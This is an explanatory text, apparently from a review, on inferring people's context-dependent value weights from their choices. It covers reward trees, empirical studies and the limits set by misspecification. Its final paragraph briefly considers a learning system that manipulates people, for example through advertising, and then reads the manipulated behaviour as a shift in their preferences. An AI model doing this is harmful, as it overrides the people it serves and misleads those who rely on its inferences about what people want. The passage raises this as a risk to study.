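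### Minutes per litre

Trade-off rates are safer to report than weights, because they don't depend on the units of the scores. Suppose one unit of efficiency is ten minutes and one unit of sustainability is a litre of fuel. A driver whose efficiency weight is w would then accept a delay of

10 × (1 − w) / w minutes

to save a litre of fuel. For a weight of 2/3, this is five minutes. A reader can also judge the rate from experience, whereas few people know whether 0.67 is a sensible weight for efficiency.

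Rates become unstable when the weight in the denominator is small. An efficiency weight of 0.1 implies 90 minutes per litre, and a weight of 0.05 implies 190. For a driver with such a small weight, it is better to report the reverse rate, the fuel she would burn to save a minute.

Some values, such as fairness, have no natural unit. A researcher could still report how many extra minutes of housework someone would accept to avoid a particular unequal division of chores. A similar approach works if a value's score is not proportional to anything measurable, but the trade-off then differs from case to case, so the researcher has to report it for specific examples.

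### Testing a table of weights

Here are the weights for the driver whose priorities depend on the purpose of the trip:

| Purpose | Efficiency | Sustainability | Minutes accepted per litre saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Holiday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

To test this table, a reader needs choices that the learner did not use to estimate the weights. The table below shows how often the driver should take the slower of two routes if β, her choice consistency, is 10.

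| The slower route | Business | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes longer, saves 1 litre | 60% | 98% |
| 6 minutes longer, saves 1 litre | 6% | 88% |
| 8 minutes longer, saves 0.5 litres | under 1% | 18% |

The six-minute detour is the best test of whether the trip's purpose matters, because six minutes per litre lies between the driver's two rates. Suppose she takes it on 2 of 20 business trips and 15 of 20 holiday trips. A driver with a fixed efficiency weight of 2/3 would take it 34% of the time on both kinds of trip. These choices are more than 5,000 times as probable under the contextual weights as under the fixed ones. But the table predicts about 18 holiday detours, not 15, so the holiday rate may be a little lower than ten minutes per litre, or the driver may be less consistent on holiday.

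### Keeping the number of contexts small

Two named contexts with two weights each are easy to read, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest representing more complicated preferences with contextual weights rather than a neural network.

Contextual weights can't replace every non-linear rule, though. Suppose a driver judges each route by its worse score and can choose between three routes on the same business trip:

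| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.1 | −2.1 |

The driver takes C, whose worse score is −2.1, over A and B, whose worse scores are both −3.0. No weighted sum ranks C first, because C totals −2.1 under any weights and at least one of A and B always totals −2.0 or more. Letting the weights depend on context does not help, because the context is the same for all three routes.

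If a neural network computes the weights from the context, a reader can easily check the weights for any one trip. It is harder to find out how the network behaves in general, for example whether it ever gives safety a weight near zero. A table could list the weights for all 192 combinations of purpose, weather and hour in the earlier example, but few people would read it, and a continuous feature such as temperature would make a complete table impossible. Another option is to fit a small decision tree to the network's output and report how often the tree and the network give different best routes.

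Clustering reduces the number of weight vectors by giving similar contexts the same weights. The question is how many clusters to keep. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues face it when they group agents, and they use two measures that would also work for contexts. Representativeness is the share of comparisons that the clusters' weights rank as the agents did, averaged over the agents. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. They look for clusters that make

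(1 − representativeness) / conciseness

small. Suppose five clusters reproduce 96% of comparisons, but two of them disagree on only 2% of pairs. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. If two clusters reproduce 92% and disagree on 20%, the ratio is 0.4, so the smaller set is better.

Clustering alone doesn't explain which contexts belong together. If a cluster contains wet business trips and Sunday errands, the reader may not know where to put a wet errand. Rules and trees state the conditions. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail, so a reader has to remember nine conditions to understand the tenth rule. In a tree, the reader only has to follow the tests on one path, and a tree of depth three has at most eight weight vectors. The simplest trees test one feature at a time, such as whether the trip is for business. A test on a weighted combination of purpose, weather and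 hour might fit better but would be much harder to understand.

### What researchers found by reading reward trees

Experiments have represented the reward itself as a tree. Each leaf assigns one number to a region of states and actions, whereas a leaf in a tree for contextual weights would hold a weight vector.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned such trees from comparisons of trajectories. Their algorithm estimates how good each trajectory is, divides that estimate evenly among its time steps, and splits the states and actions into regions that explain the estimates. It then prunes the tree using a penalty for each leaf, giving up some accuracy for a shorter explanation.

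In one experiment, 62 people supplied the comparisons for four simulated tasks. Agents trained on the resulting trees did well on two of the tasks. In a third, a car was supposed to drive to a goal but sometimes drove straight ahead instead. The car's tree explains this behaviour, because it penalised leaving a narrow strip around the starting line and, in some regions, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right and had driven forward in most of the recorded successes, so the learning algorithm treated a side effect of success as its cause.

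A tree of contexts could go wrong in the same way. If a driver makes most business trips before 9:30, the learner may split on the time of day instead of the purpose. A reader who sees "before 9:30" in the tree can suspect the split and look for business trips in the afternoon. The same mistake would be much harder to notice in a neural network.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees with soft splits, which send each input left or right with some probability so that gradient descent can train the whole tree. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within a marked stretch of track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart reached the end of that stretch. The learned tree had three splits, mostly based on the pole's angle, and none captured the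 limits of the track.

Agents trained on this tree scored 191 to 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position, so those scores showed no problem. When they started at the edge of the track, they scored 8 or 9, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown could see the fault in the tree before training an agent. A neural reward model had the same fault, but they could discover it only by training an agent and testing it.

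Larger trees lose this advantage. On a grid of handwritten digits, where the digit in each square set its reward, a tree of depth four achieved 97.3% of the best possible return, about the same as a neural network. But Kalra and Brown found the tree hard to interpret, and the result required averaging over all 16 leaves. When they used only the most probable leaf, so that a reader could trace each reward to a few tests, the return fell to 92.9%. On two Atari games, the trees generally did worse than a neural network.

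Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, measured how making the learned reward readable affected performance on three simulated flying tasks. The learner received 1,000 comparisons calculated from a known reward and produced trees with about 20 leaves. The table shows how much performance agents lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a percentage of the gap between agents trained on the true reward and random flying. A negative loss means they did better with the learned reward.

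| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight flight path | 0% | 12% |
| Chase an erratic aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% |

The tree did worst on the simplest task, where the true reward was a weighted sum of three features, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The trees were better suited to sharp limits. In the chase, where the true reward included a large penalty for flying too low, the tree-trained agent dropped below the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. For contextual values, these results favour using a tree to separate the contexts and a weighted sum within each one.

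In all three papers, the researchers interpreted the trees themselves, and they knew what the agents were supposed to do. Missing track limits are easy to spot for someone who knows they should be there. The researchers did not test whether other people could find such faults.

### Do people recognise their own weights?

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked people to judge what a learner had inferred about them. A language model first produced ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas, such as privacy and tradition, and ten for films, such as humour and suspense. Each participant then made 20 choices, and the learner used these to estimate a weight for each dimension. The study had 450 participants for dilemmas and 449 for films.

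The named dimensions predicted people's other choices about as well as ten dimensions chosen only to capture as much variation between the options as possible, and they did better on dilemmas.

After each choice, some participants saw the learner's main inferences in words. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". At the end, participants compared a summary based on their choices and corrections with one based on their choices alone. The table shows how the corrections affected accuracy and how strongly participants preferred the corrected summary, rated on a six-point scale centred on zero.

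| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Corrections usually helped, which is good evidence that people can usefully contest learned weights. But when people confirmed or removed inferences about films, they clearly preferred the corrected summary even though the corrections did not improve the predictions. They may have preferred it because it repeated the feedback they had just given. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers readjusted the learner's settings before calculating accuracy, while participants judged summaries made with the original settings. Even when a person agrees with a set of weights, the weights still need to be tested on new choices.

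People may also object to the weighted sum itself. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about which patients should receive a kidney. Participants differed in which facts about the patients they considered, how they valued those facts and how they settled difficult cases. Some changed their preferences while explaining them. Someone who decides hard cases by a separate rule cannot correct the model by adjusting a weight. If people revise their priorities while checking the weights, they may also no longer agree with their earlier choices.

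### What to publish with the weights

A report on the driver above could look like this:

| | Business | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Trips observed | 32 | 8 |
| Weather on those trips | Dry and wet | Dry only |
| Efficiency weight | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Minutes accepted per litre saved | 2.5 (1.1 to 4.3) | 10 (4.3 to 23) |

The ranges extend two standard errors either side of the estimate, using the earlier calculation for uncorrelated scores. They only just touch, so the driver's priorities probably depend on the purpose of the trip, but the holiday rate is very uncertain. The second row shows that any prediction for a wet holiday comes from the learner's assumptions about how contexts resemble each other.

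If different weights fit the choices equally well, as happened in Roadworld, the report should give the full range of weights that fit, not only standard errors. With three or more values, giving a separate range for each value can mislead, because a high weight for one value may fit only with a low weight for another. A few complete weight vectors from different parts of the range would show this.

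The learner can also use a wide range to decide what to ask next. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) names the feature it is uncertain about and then requests demonstrations. A learner that cannot separate the weight on fuel from the weight on time could likewise ask the driver about routes where saving fuel takes more time.

The report should define how it scores each value, including the units. If the learner inferred the scores from people's judgements, the report should also say who made them. For a shared grounding, it should give what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call coherence, the share of people's own judgements about a value that the grounding reproduces. When coherence on a value is low, differences in its weight may not reflect differences in how much the value matters to people.

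Weights learned for individuals need to be shown to be reproducible. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about features such as response length, separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Using a statistical model, they found that people did differ consistently in some of these weights, but that a median of six conversations per person was far too few to measure them. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, so consistency in a person's stated reasons doesn't show that the learner has estimated their priorities well.

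Learned weights should be dated, because a person's weights can change from day to day. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a study in which participants compared 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. For many participants, the weights on the patients' features varied significantly between days.

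## What has been found with human choices?

The most direct way to find out whether a person's weights depend on context is to observe the same person choosing in several known contexts, with a range of trade-offs in each. Few datasets come close to this. Researchers have estimated weights from the choices of rail passengers, game players, taxi drivers, ride-hail customers and transplant doctors, but usually each person appears in only one context, or nobody recorded the context. In the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, the twelve people who taught the robot answered questions about several contexts, but the questions were about the scores, not the weights.

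### Swiss rail passengers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues analysed a survey of 388 rail passengers in Switzerland. Each passenger said nine times which of two connections they would prefer. The connections differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The passengers may have chosen differently when actually travelling.

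The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer changes. They generated the comparisons for the grounding from rules like this one, without asking the passengers. The learner then fitted the grounding, the weights and the groups of passengers together. Its input didn't include anyone's income, access to a car or reason for travelling.

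A single value system for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices. It put a weight of 0.99 on comfort and almost none on time or cost. Two value systems matched 81.5%, and three matched 84.5%. The table shows the three groups, averaged over ten runs, with the weights in the order time, cost, comfort.

| Group | Passengers | Weights | Choices matched | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
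| Comfort-focused | 262 | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time-focused | 88 | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost-focused | 38 | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Before rounding, the share of business travellers in the time-focused group was 143% above the average, and the share of shoppers in the cost-focused group was 92% above it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people typically put time first on business trips and prefer cheaper options on shopping trips.

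The shopping result is based on only about six shoppers, 16% of a group of 38, where one would expect three. If the passengers had been grouped at random, this group would have had six or more shoppers almost one time in ten. The business result is much stronger, with about 20 people where one would expect eight. Both patterns appeared consistently across the ten runs, but every run used the same passengers, so this consistency doesn't show whether the patterns would hold for other passengers.

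The improvement from one value system to three is also small, at about one more matched choice for every three passengers. The learner put each passenger in the group that best fitted their nine choices, and the researchers measured the fit on those same choices. Some improvement would therefore have appeared even if all the passengers had shared the same weights.

### Different purposes or different people?

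Each passenger in the survey has only one trip purpose, so the table would look the same whether people care more about time when they travel on business or people who always care about time are more likely to have jobs that involve business travel. The time-focused passengers also had higher household incomes than the cost-focused ones (about $84,000 versus $69,000), and more of them had a car available (43% versus 31%). These differences could explain their choices even if trip purpose had no effect.

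The groups are evidence that purpose alone doesn't set the weights, because the business travellers were not all in the same one. About 20 were in the time-focused group and 16 in the comfort-focused one, and more than three quarters of the time-focused group were travelling for other reasons. Each passenger made only nine choices, so some were probably put in the wrong group, and the true link with purpose could be stronger than the table suggests.

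A new survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking every passenger to imagine both a business trip and a shopping trip. If the weights depend only on the person, they would stay the same for both trips.

### What did "comfort" measure?

In 28% of the choices, neither connection was better on both headway and changes. The researchers did not specify which connection was more comfortable in these cases, so the learner could give either one the higher comfort score. They suggest that this may explain the weight of 0.99. The comfort score came from a neural network that also received travel time and cost, so if one connection had fewer changes but a longer headway, the network could give the higher score to whichever was cheaper or faster.

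This is probably not the whole explanation. If the comfort score decided every prediction, as a weight of 0.99 suggests, then even a learner that matched all of the open cases would have had to match about 73% of the others to reach 80.7% overall. That would mean passengers chose the connection with the shorter headway and fewer changes at least that often in those cases. But those connections may also have been faster, so passengers could have chosen them to save time.

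The weights also changed when the researchers enforced the grounding less strictly. All four results in the table are for a single reward function shared by everyone.

| Treatment of the grounding | Choices matched | Grounding comparisons matched (time, cost, comfort) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values, only a neural network | 96.4% | About 50% or less | – |
| Grounding loosely enforced | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% | (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) |
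| Grounding strictly enforced | 80.7% | 100%, 100%, 100% | (0, 0, 0.99) |
| Grounding fitted first, then frozen | 75.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% | – |

One version of the learner would assign cost about a third of the total weight, while another version fitted to the same choices would assign it zero weight.

The network without values matched 96.4% of the choices with one reward function for all 388 people, whereas three value systems matched 84.5%. The network was flexible enough to have memorised some of the choices. But if much of its advantage did not come from memorisation, some of the apparent differences between the groups of passengers may come from fitting a weighted sum of values to a more complicated preference that they all share.

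The frozen grounding did worst because the comparisons recorded only which connection was better on each value, not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with three trains. The fast train scores (1, 0) on time and cost, the cheap train scores (0, 1), and a third train lies between them on both. Scores of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) for the third train are both consistent with that order. Suppose a passenger likes the fast train best, then the cheap one, then the third. With the first scores, weights of (0.6, 0.4) reproduce this ranking, giving totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With the second, no weights can, because preferring the fast train to the cheap one requires more weight on time than on cost, and preferring the cheap train to the third requires more weight on cost than on time.

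A learner that fixes the grounding too early can therefore settle on scores that no weights could match. Fitting the grounding and the weights together avoids this, but it lets the passengers' choices influence what the values mean.

### Two groups in a cooking game

Differences between groups are easier to study than differences between contexts. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 US adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each played an online game in which two cooks deliver as many onion soups as they can in 60 seconds. Participants did not know that the other cook was a computer program. That cook had to walk much further for onions, and participants could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, which left them less time for their own soups.

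In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

The researchers then cut the first-round games into 2,958 sequences, each lasting from when a participant picked up an onion until they put it down. For each group, they used maximum entropy IRL to train a neural network that computes a reward from 18 numbers describing the state of the game. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the reward for White participants.

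Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these rewards transfer to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the Latino-trained reward always favoured sharing more than the White-trained one did. In a harder test, an artificial agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each of 100 steps. The researchers matched the kitchen features to this money task by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has money". The agent with the Latino-trained reward donated more often.

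No people took part in the donation test, so it does not show that Latino participants would donate more. The result also follows closely from the rewards the researchers gave the agents. For every step on which its partner had money, one agent received 0.27 and the other received 0.08, and the agent with the larger reward was more willing to donate. The test does show that a reward function can be applied to a new problem, whereas a record of onion deliveries could not be. Oliveira and colleagues propose running the donation game with people.

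This comparison between two groups doesn't show whether a person's value weights change with context. Each group has one reward function, which describes its average behaviour and would predict an individual's sharing poorly. The groups also differed in their share of women, which was 78% among the White participants and 52% among the Latino participants.

The experiment also changed the same people's circumstances between rounds, although the researchers did not use this change for IRL. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen. A random half were paired with a program that gave them onions, and the others with one that never did. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

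Because the assignment was random, receiving help very probably caused the increase. Fitting separate rewards to the first and third rounds would show how much the reward for helping had changed, but not why. Participants who had received an onion might care more about the other cook, or might just have learned how useful an onion is.

### Taxi routes in Shanghai

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used one set of weights for all drivers and trips in their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) let the reward depend on a context that stays fixed during a trip. In their framework, this context can include the trip's purpose, the weather, the time of day and the driver's identity.

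Their data came from GPS records of occupied taxis in Shanghai over six days in April 2015. They kept 24,470 trips that covered at least 15 stretches of road, because on shorter trips about 80% of drivers took the shortest path. The model predicted routes significantly better than standard models from transport research, and better than two methods that copied the drivers' actions without recovering a reward. It also did best on trips to destinations missing from the training data.

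This is limited evidence that drivers' value weights depend on context. In the main experiments, the context consisted of features such as the remaining distance to the destination and the number of turns on the shortest path there. Without such features, the learning method has trouble producing routes that reach the destination, and its predictions get much worse. The features may therefore have helped mainly by steering the model towards the destination, rather than by capturing a change in what drivers care about. The competing models were also simpler in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context.

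Zhao and Liang tested one other kind of context, the driver's identity. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, they let the model learn a short list of numbers describing each driver. The predicted routes then differed from the real ones by 22.3% on average, down from 24.5%, and the model gave a typical real trip about 40% more probability. So drivers differ, but one shared reward predicted routes nearly as well as individual rewards, even for the busiest drivers.

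The effects of trip purpose are also hard to study with taxi routes, because the driver is working whether the passenger is late for a meeting or on holiday. If the driver takes a faster road at the passenger's request, the route reflects both people's priorities.

### Liver transplants over 25 years

Priorities can also shift slowly, and then the year serves as the context. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied US records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. When an organ became available, doctors had to choose one of the patients on the waiting list. ("Contextual" in the title refers to the features of the patients and organs, which describe the options, not the circumstances of the choice.)

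The model scores each patient by a weighted sum of eight features, including age and several blood tests, and gives patients with higher scores a higher probability of receiving the organ. The weights follow a random walk, as in the model of thirsty mice described earlier. The researchers divided the size of each weight by the total size of all the weights to obtain each feature's relative importance.

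Two of the blood tests, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), were the least important features in 2000. They became much more important during the following decade, less important towards its end, and more important again from 2015. The model was given no information about policy, but these shifts fit changes in the rules. In 2002, the United States introduced the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease and relies heavily on these two tests. Doctors later increasingly used exceptions for patients whose condition the score did not reflect, and in 2015 a new rule capped those exceptions.

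The fit was not perfect, because bilirubin, another part of the MELD score, gained importance only from 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller role in the score may explain the delay, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

Real doctors' weights are unknown, so the researchers checked accuracy with simulated doctors. For one who suddenly switched from equal weights to the right ones, the method that let weights change had an average error of 0.150. A method that assumed fixed weights had an error of 0.262, which was worse than the 0.238 from ignoring the choices and guessing that all the features always mattered equally.

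The study is good evidence that IRL can detect a real change in priorities from choices alone. It is less clear whose priorities changed, because the "agent" is the whole American system for allocating livers, with many doctors and official rules. If a rule requires doctors to rank patients by MELD score, the weight on creatinine rises even if no doctor's own values have changed. The model itself represents the change as learning. It assumes that doctors always aim for good outcomes and that their beliefs about which features predict those outcomes develop.

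### The same riders at different hours

The large study that comes closest to observing one person's choices in several contexts is an economics paper, *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025). It uses data on 1.9 million requests by 113,916 riders on Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague. Nearby taxi drivers bid for each request, and the rider chooses between offers with different prices and waiting times, or declines them all. The platform identifies each rider, so the researchers could follow the same people across different hours and places.

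At every time of day, between 58% and 70% of requests involved a choice between paying more and waiting longer. Some drivers consistently bid higher than others, and which drivers are near a rider is nearly random, so prices varied in ways that had little to do with how badly people wanted a ride.

They used a logit model, which has the same form as the maximum entropy formula. Dividing a rider's weight on waiting by the weight on price gives the value of time, a trade-off rate like the earlier minutes per litre. It averaged $13.21 an hour, or 22 cents per minute of waiting saved.

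During working hours, riders chose the cheapest offer less often and the quickest more often. An earlier working paper on the same platform, *The Value of Time*, put the value of time 16% lower outside working hours than during them. For a rider whose weights on time and money were both 0.5 during working hours, this would mean a time weight of about 0.46 outside them. Differences between riders were far larger, with the top quarter valuing time about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter. Buchholz and colleagues found that most of the variation came from lasting differences between riders, not from the hour or the place.

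This comparison concerns the average rider's response to the time of day. In the model, a rider's weight on waiting is a sum:

weight on waiting = rider's own term + pickup term + destination term + time-of-day term

The time-of-day term is the same for every rider. If half the riders became much more impatient during working hours and the other half did not change, the model would estimate a moderate change for all of them. Riders made only about 17 requests each on average, or three to four in each of the model's five periods of the day, which is too few to estimate a separate change for each rider without relying heavily on data from other riders.

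The hour is also only a rough guide to the purpose of a trip, which the platform did not record. Part of the change may come from the scores instead of the weights. As Buchholz and colleagues note, employers may reimburse business trips during the day, and a rider who pays only half the fare will seem to value time twice as highly. If employers in effect covered 16% of every fare during working hours, the entire 16% gap would appear without any change in riders' priorities. To rule this out, researchers would need to know who paid for each trip.

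### The same questions on different days

People's priorities can shift from day to day even when the context stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as life years gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had earlier asked people to make repeated kidney choices over up to ten sessions, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another.

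On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when the two patients were close in the participant's own estimated ranking. The usual noise model predicts this pattern, although Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that the changes are more than random noise. One fixed set of weights could produce the whole range if the two patients' scores were about twice as far apart in the easiest questions as in the hardest.

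Only changes over time can be evidence that the weights themselves drifted. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models from the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Estimating eight weights from only 60 answers makes some disagreement inevitable, but this would affect neighbouring and distant sessions equally, so it cannot explain the trend.

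For the 153 participants whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on one session also made more errors as time passed. This trend was clear for three of the four sessions that the researchers used for training. Changing weights would explain it, but so would growing carelessness, since tired people are harder to predict even if their priorities stay the same. (The researchers also report that these participants' weights shifted more and more across sessions. However, their measure adds up the squared changes so far, so it can never fall.)

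The half of participants with the most consistent answers changed in a more orderly way, coming to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out their priorities by making the choices, in which case the later weights describe them better. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and should also ask people for their reasons.

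Any study of contextual weights has to allow for this kind of drift. If researchers asked about business trips on Monday and holidays on Thursday, they would probably find different weights even if the trip's purpose had no effect. They could avoid this by mixing both purposes into every session, so that drift affects both equally.

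## Do the learned weights show values or something else?

Suppose a learner estimates a driver's efficiency weight from thousands of trips that involve many different trade-offs, and gets 0.8 for business trips and 0.5 for holiday trips. The difference is far too large to be noise. But it may not show that she values time less on holiday, because other things also differ between the two kinds of trip.

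| What may differ on holiday | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She thinks the city is jammed at weekends | Show her the current travel times |
| Options or information | Her hire car's navigation never suggests the city route | Suggest it |
| Habit | On work days she follows her usual route without thinking | See whether she returns to it after a long road closure |
| Framing | The hire car displays fuel use but not time | Change the display |
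| Social pressure | A friend in the car disapproves of waste | Compare trips she makes alone |
| Bias | On business, she overestimates how long delays last | Compare her estimates with the actual delays |
| Values | A lost hour matters less to her | Rule out the other explanations |

Only the bottom row describes a change in values. In the other cases, the learner's model of how she chooses is wrong, a problem known as misspecification.

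### A road the driver does not know

In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. The same kind of mistake can make a driver seem to dislike speed.

Suppose two roads lead from her hotel to the beach. The coast road scores −2.4 on efficiency and −1.4 on sustainability. A new road scores −1.6 on both, so it is much faster and uses slightly more fuel. Her efficiency weight is 0.8 on every trip, and her choice consistency, β, is 10. If she knew both roads, she would take the new one more than 99% of the time. But the new road isn't on her map, so she takes the coast road on all 20 trips.

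The learner assumes that she chose between the two. If w is her efficiency weight, the new road's total is higher by 0.8w − 0.2(1 − w), which equals w − 0.2.

| Efficiency weight | Predicted share of coast-road trips | Probability of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the true weight) | 0.2% | About 10⁻⁵² |
| 0 | 88% | 8% |
| −0.3 | 99% | 87% |

If the learner allows negative weights, her weight on saving time on holiday will be negative, which would imply that she prefers to go slowly. Requiring non-negative weights would make it zero instead, which would imply that she doesn't care about time on holiday.

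With one fixed set of weights for all trips, a poor fit would at least reveal a problem. Her business trips suggest a weight near 0.8, which would make her holiday choices almost impossible. With contextual weights, the learner can fit a separate weight for her holidays, which removes most of the conflict.

If the learner's model included the fact that she had never heard of the new road, it would infer nothing about her weights from these trips, because she had no choice to make. Telling her about the road would settle the question, since she would switch at once if her weight on time were 0.8, but would usually stay on the coast road if she were indifferent to time.

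Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner can also be wrong about a person's available actions and plans. If it treats an action as available when the person couldn't take it, it may infer that they strongly dislike that action. Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong explanation can predict behavior well. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that models them as enjoying boredom will be right 99% of the time. A learner with a slightly faulty model of the plan might predict less accurately, even though it describes the person better.

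### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

A learner could try to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the learner already has the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The learner only has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

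Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Consider a driver who always takes the highway. All of these pairs predict her behaviour perfectly:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Takes the highway whatever the reward |
| 1 for taking the highway, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
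| −1 for taking the highway, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The negative of what she really wants | Does the opposite of what her real planner would do with the same reward |

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The pairs in the top three rows need only a few more lines than that, so they are about as simple as possible.

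A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated, since it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much they will pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its strength for each person and product, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable pair is more complicated, but they do not prove it. They do prove that the pair in the bottom row is about as simple as the true one, given a reasonable programming language, so we cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

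The model of value weights rules out these absurd answers through its assumptions. Non-negative weights exclude the reversed reward, the grounding excludes a reward for taking the highway for its own sake, and the maximum entropy formula fixes the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake. They argue that people also rely on them whenever they judge what someone else wants. The theorem therefore means that a good fit to behaviour can't show that the learned weights are values, though it gives no reason to think the weights are wrong.

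### How contextual weights absorb mistakes

Contextual weights relax the assumption that a person's priorities stay the same across contexts. A mistake that people make in only one context can then look like a value they hold there. For example, if the driver overestimates every delay by half on business trips, she will choose exactly as if her efficiency weight and her β were higher on those trips.

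Steinhardt and Evans's example of procrastination shows how convincing the result can be. Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last day. She may care about the paper but discount the future hyperbolically, so a short delay matters a lot to her if it starts now and very little if it is far in the future. Suppose the work has a value of −1 to her, the reward is worth 2.8 and arrives a day later, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d.

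| Plan | Value to her today |
|---|---|
| Work today | −1 + 2.8/2 = 0.40 |
| Work tomorrow | −1/2 + 2.8/3 = 0.43 |
| Work in six days | −1/7 + 2.8/8 = 0.21 |
| Work in seven days | −1/8 + 2.8/9 = 0.19 |

Every day, she prefers to start tomorrow. On the last day she can't wait any longer, so she does the work because she still prefers that to missing the deadline. Yet when both possible start dates are about a week away, she prefers the earlier one.

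A learner that assumes she plans perfectly, and treats the number of days left as the context, would instead infer that the paper is worth less than 1 to her for eight days and more than 1 on the ninth. This fits all nine choices, but it misses that she wanted the paper done all along. A procrastinator would probably welcome an earlier deadline, while someone who did not yet care about the paper would have no reason to.

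The risk is greater if the system that learns the weights can also change the context. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can manipulate people, for example through advertising. Two explanations fit the manipulated people's behaviour. They may be acting against preferences that have not changed, or they may be perfectly rational, with a contextual reward function that switches when someone manipulates them.

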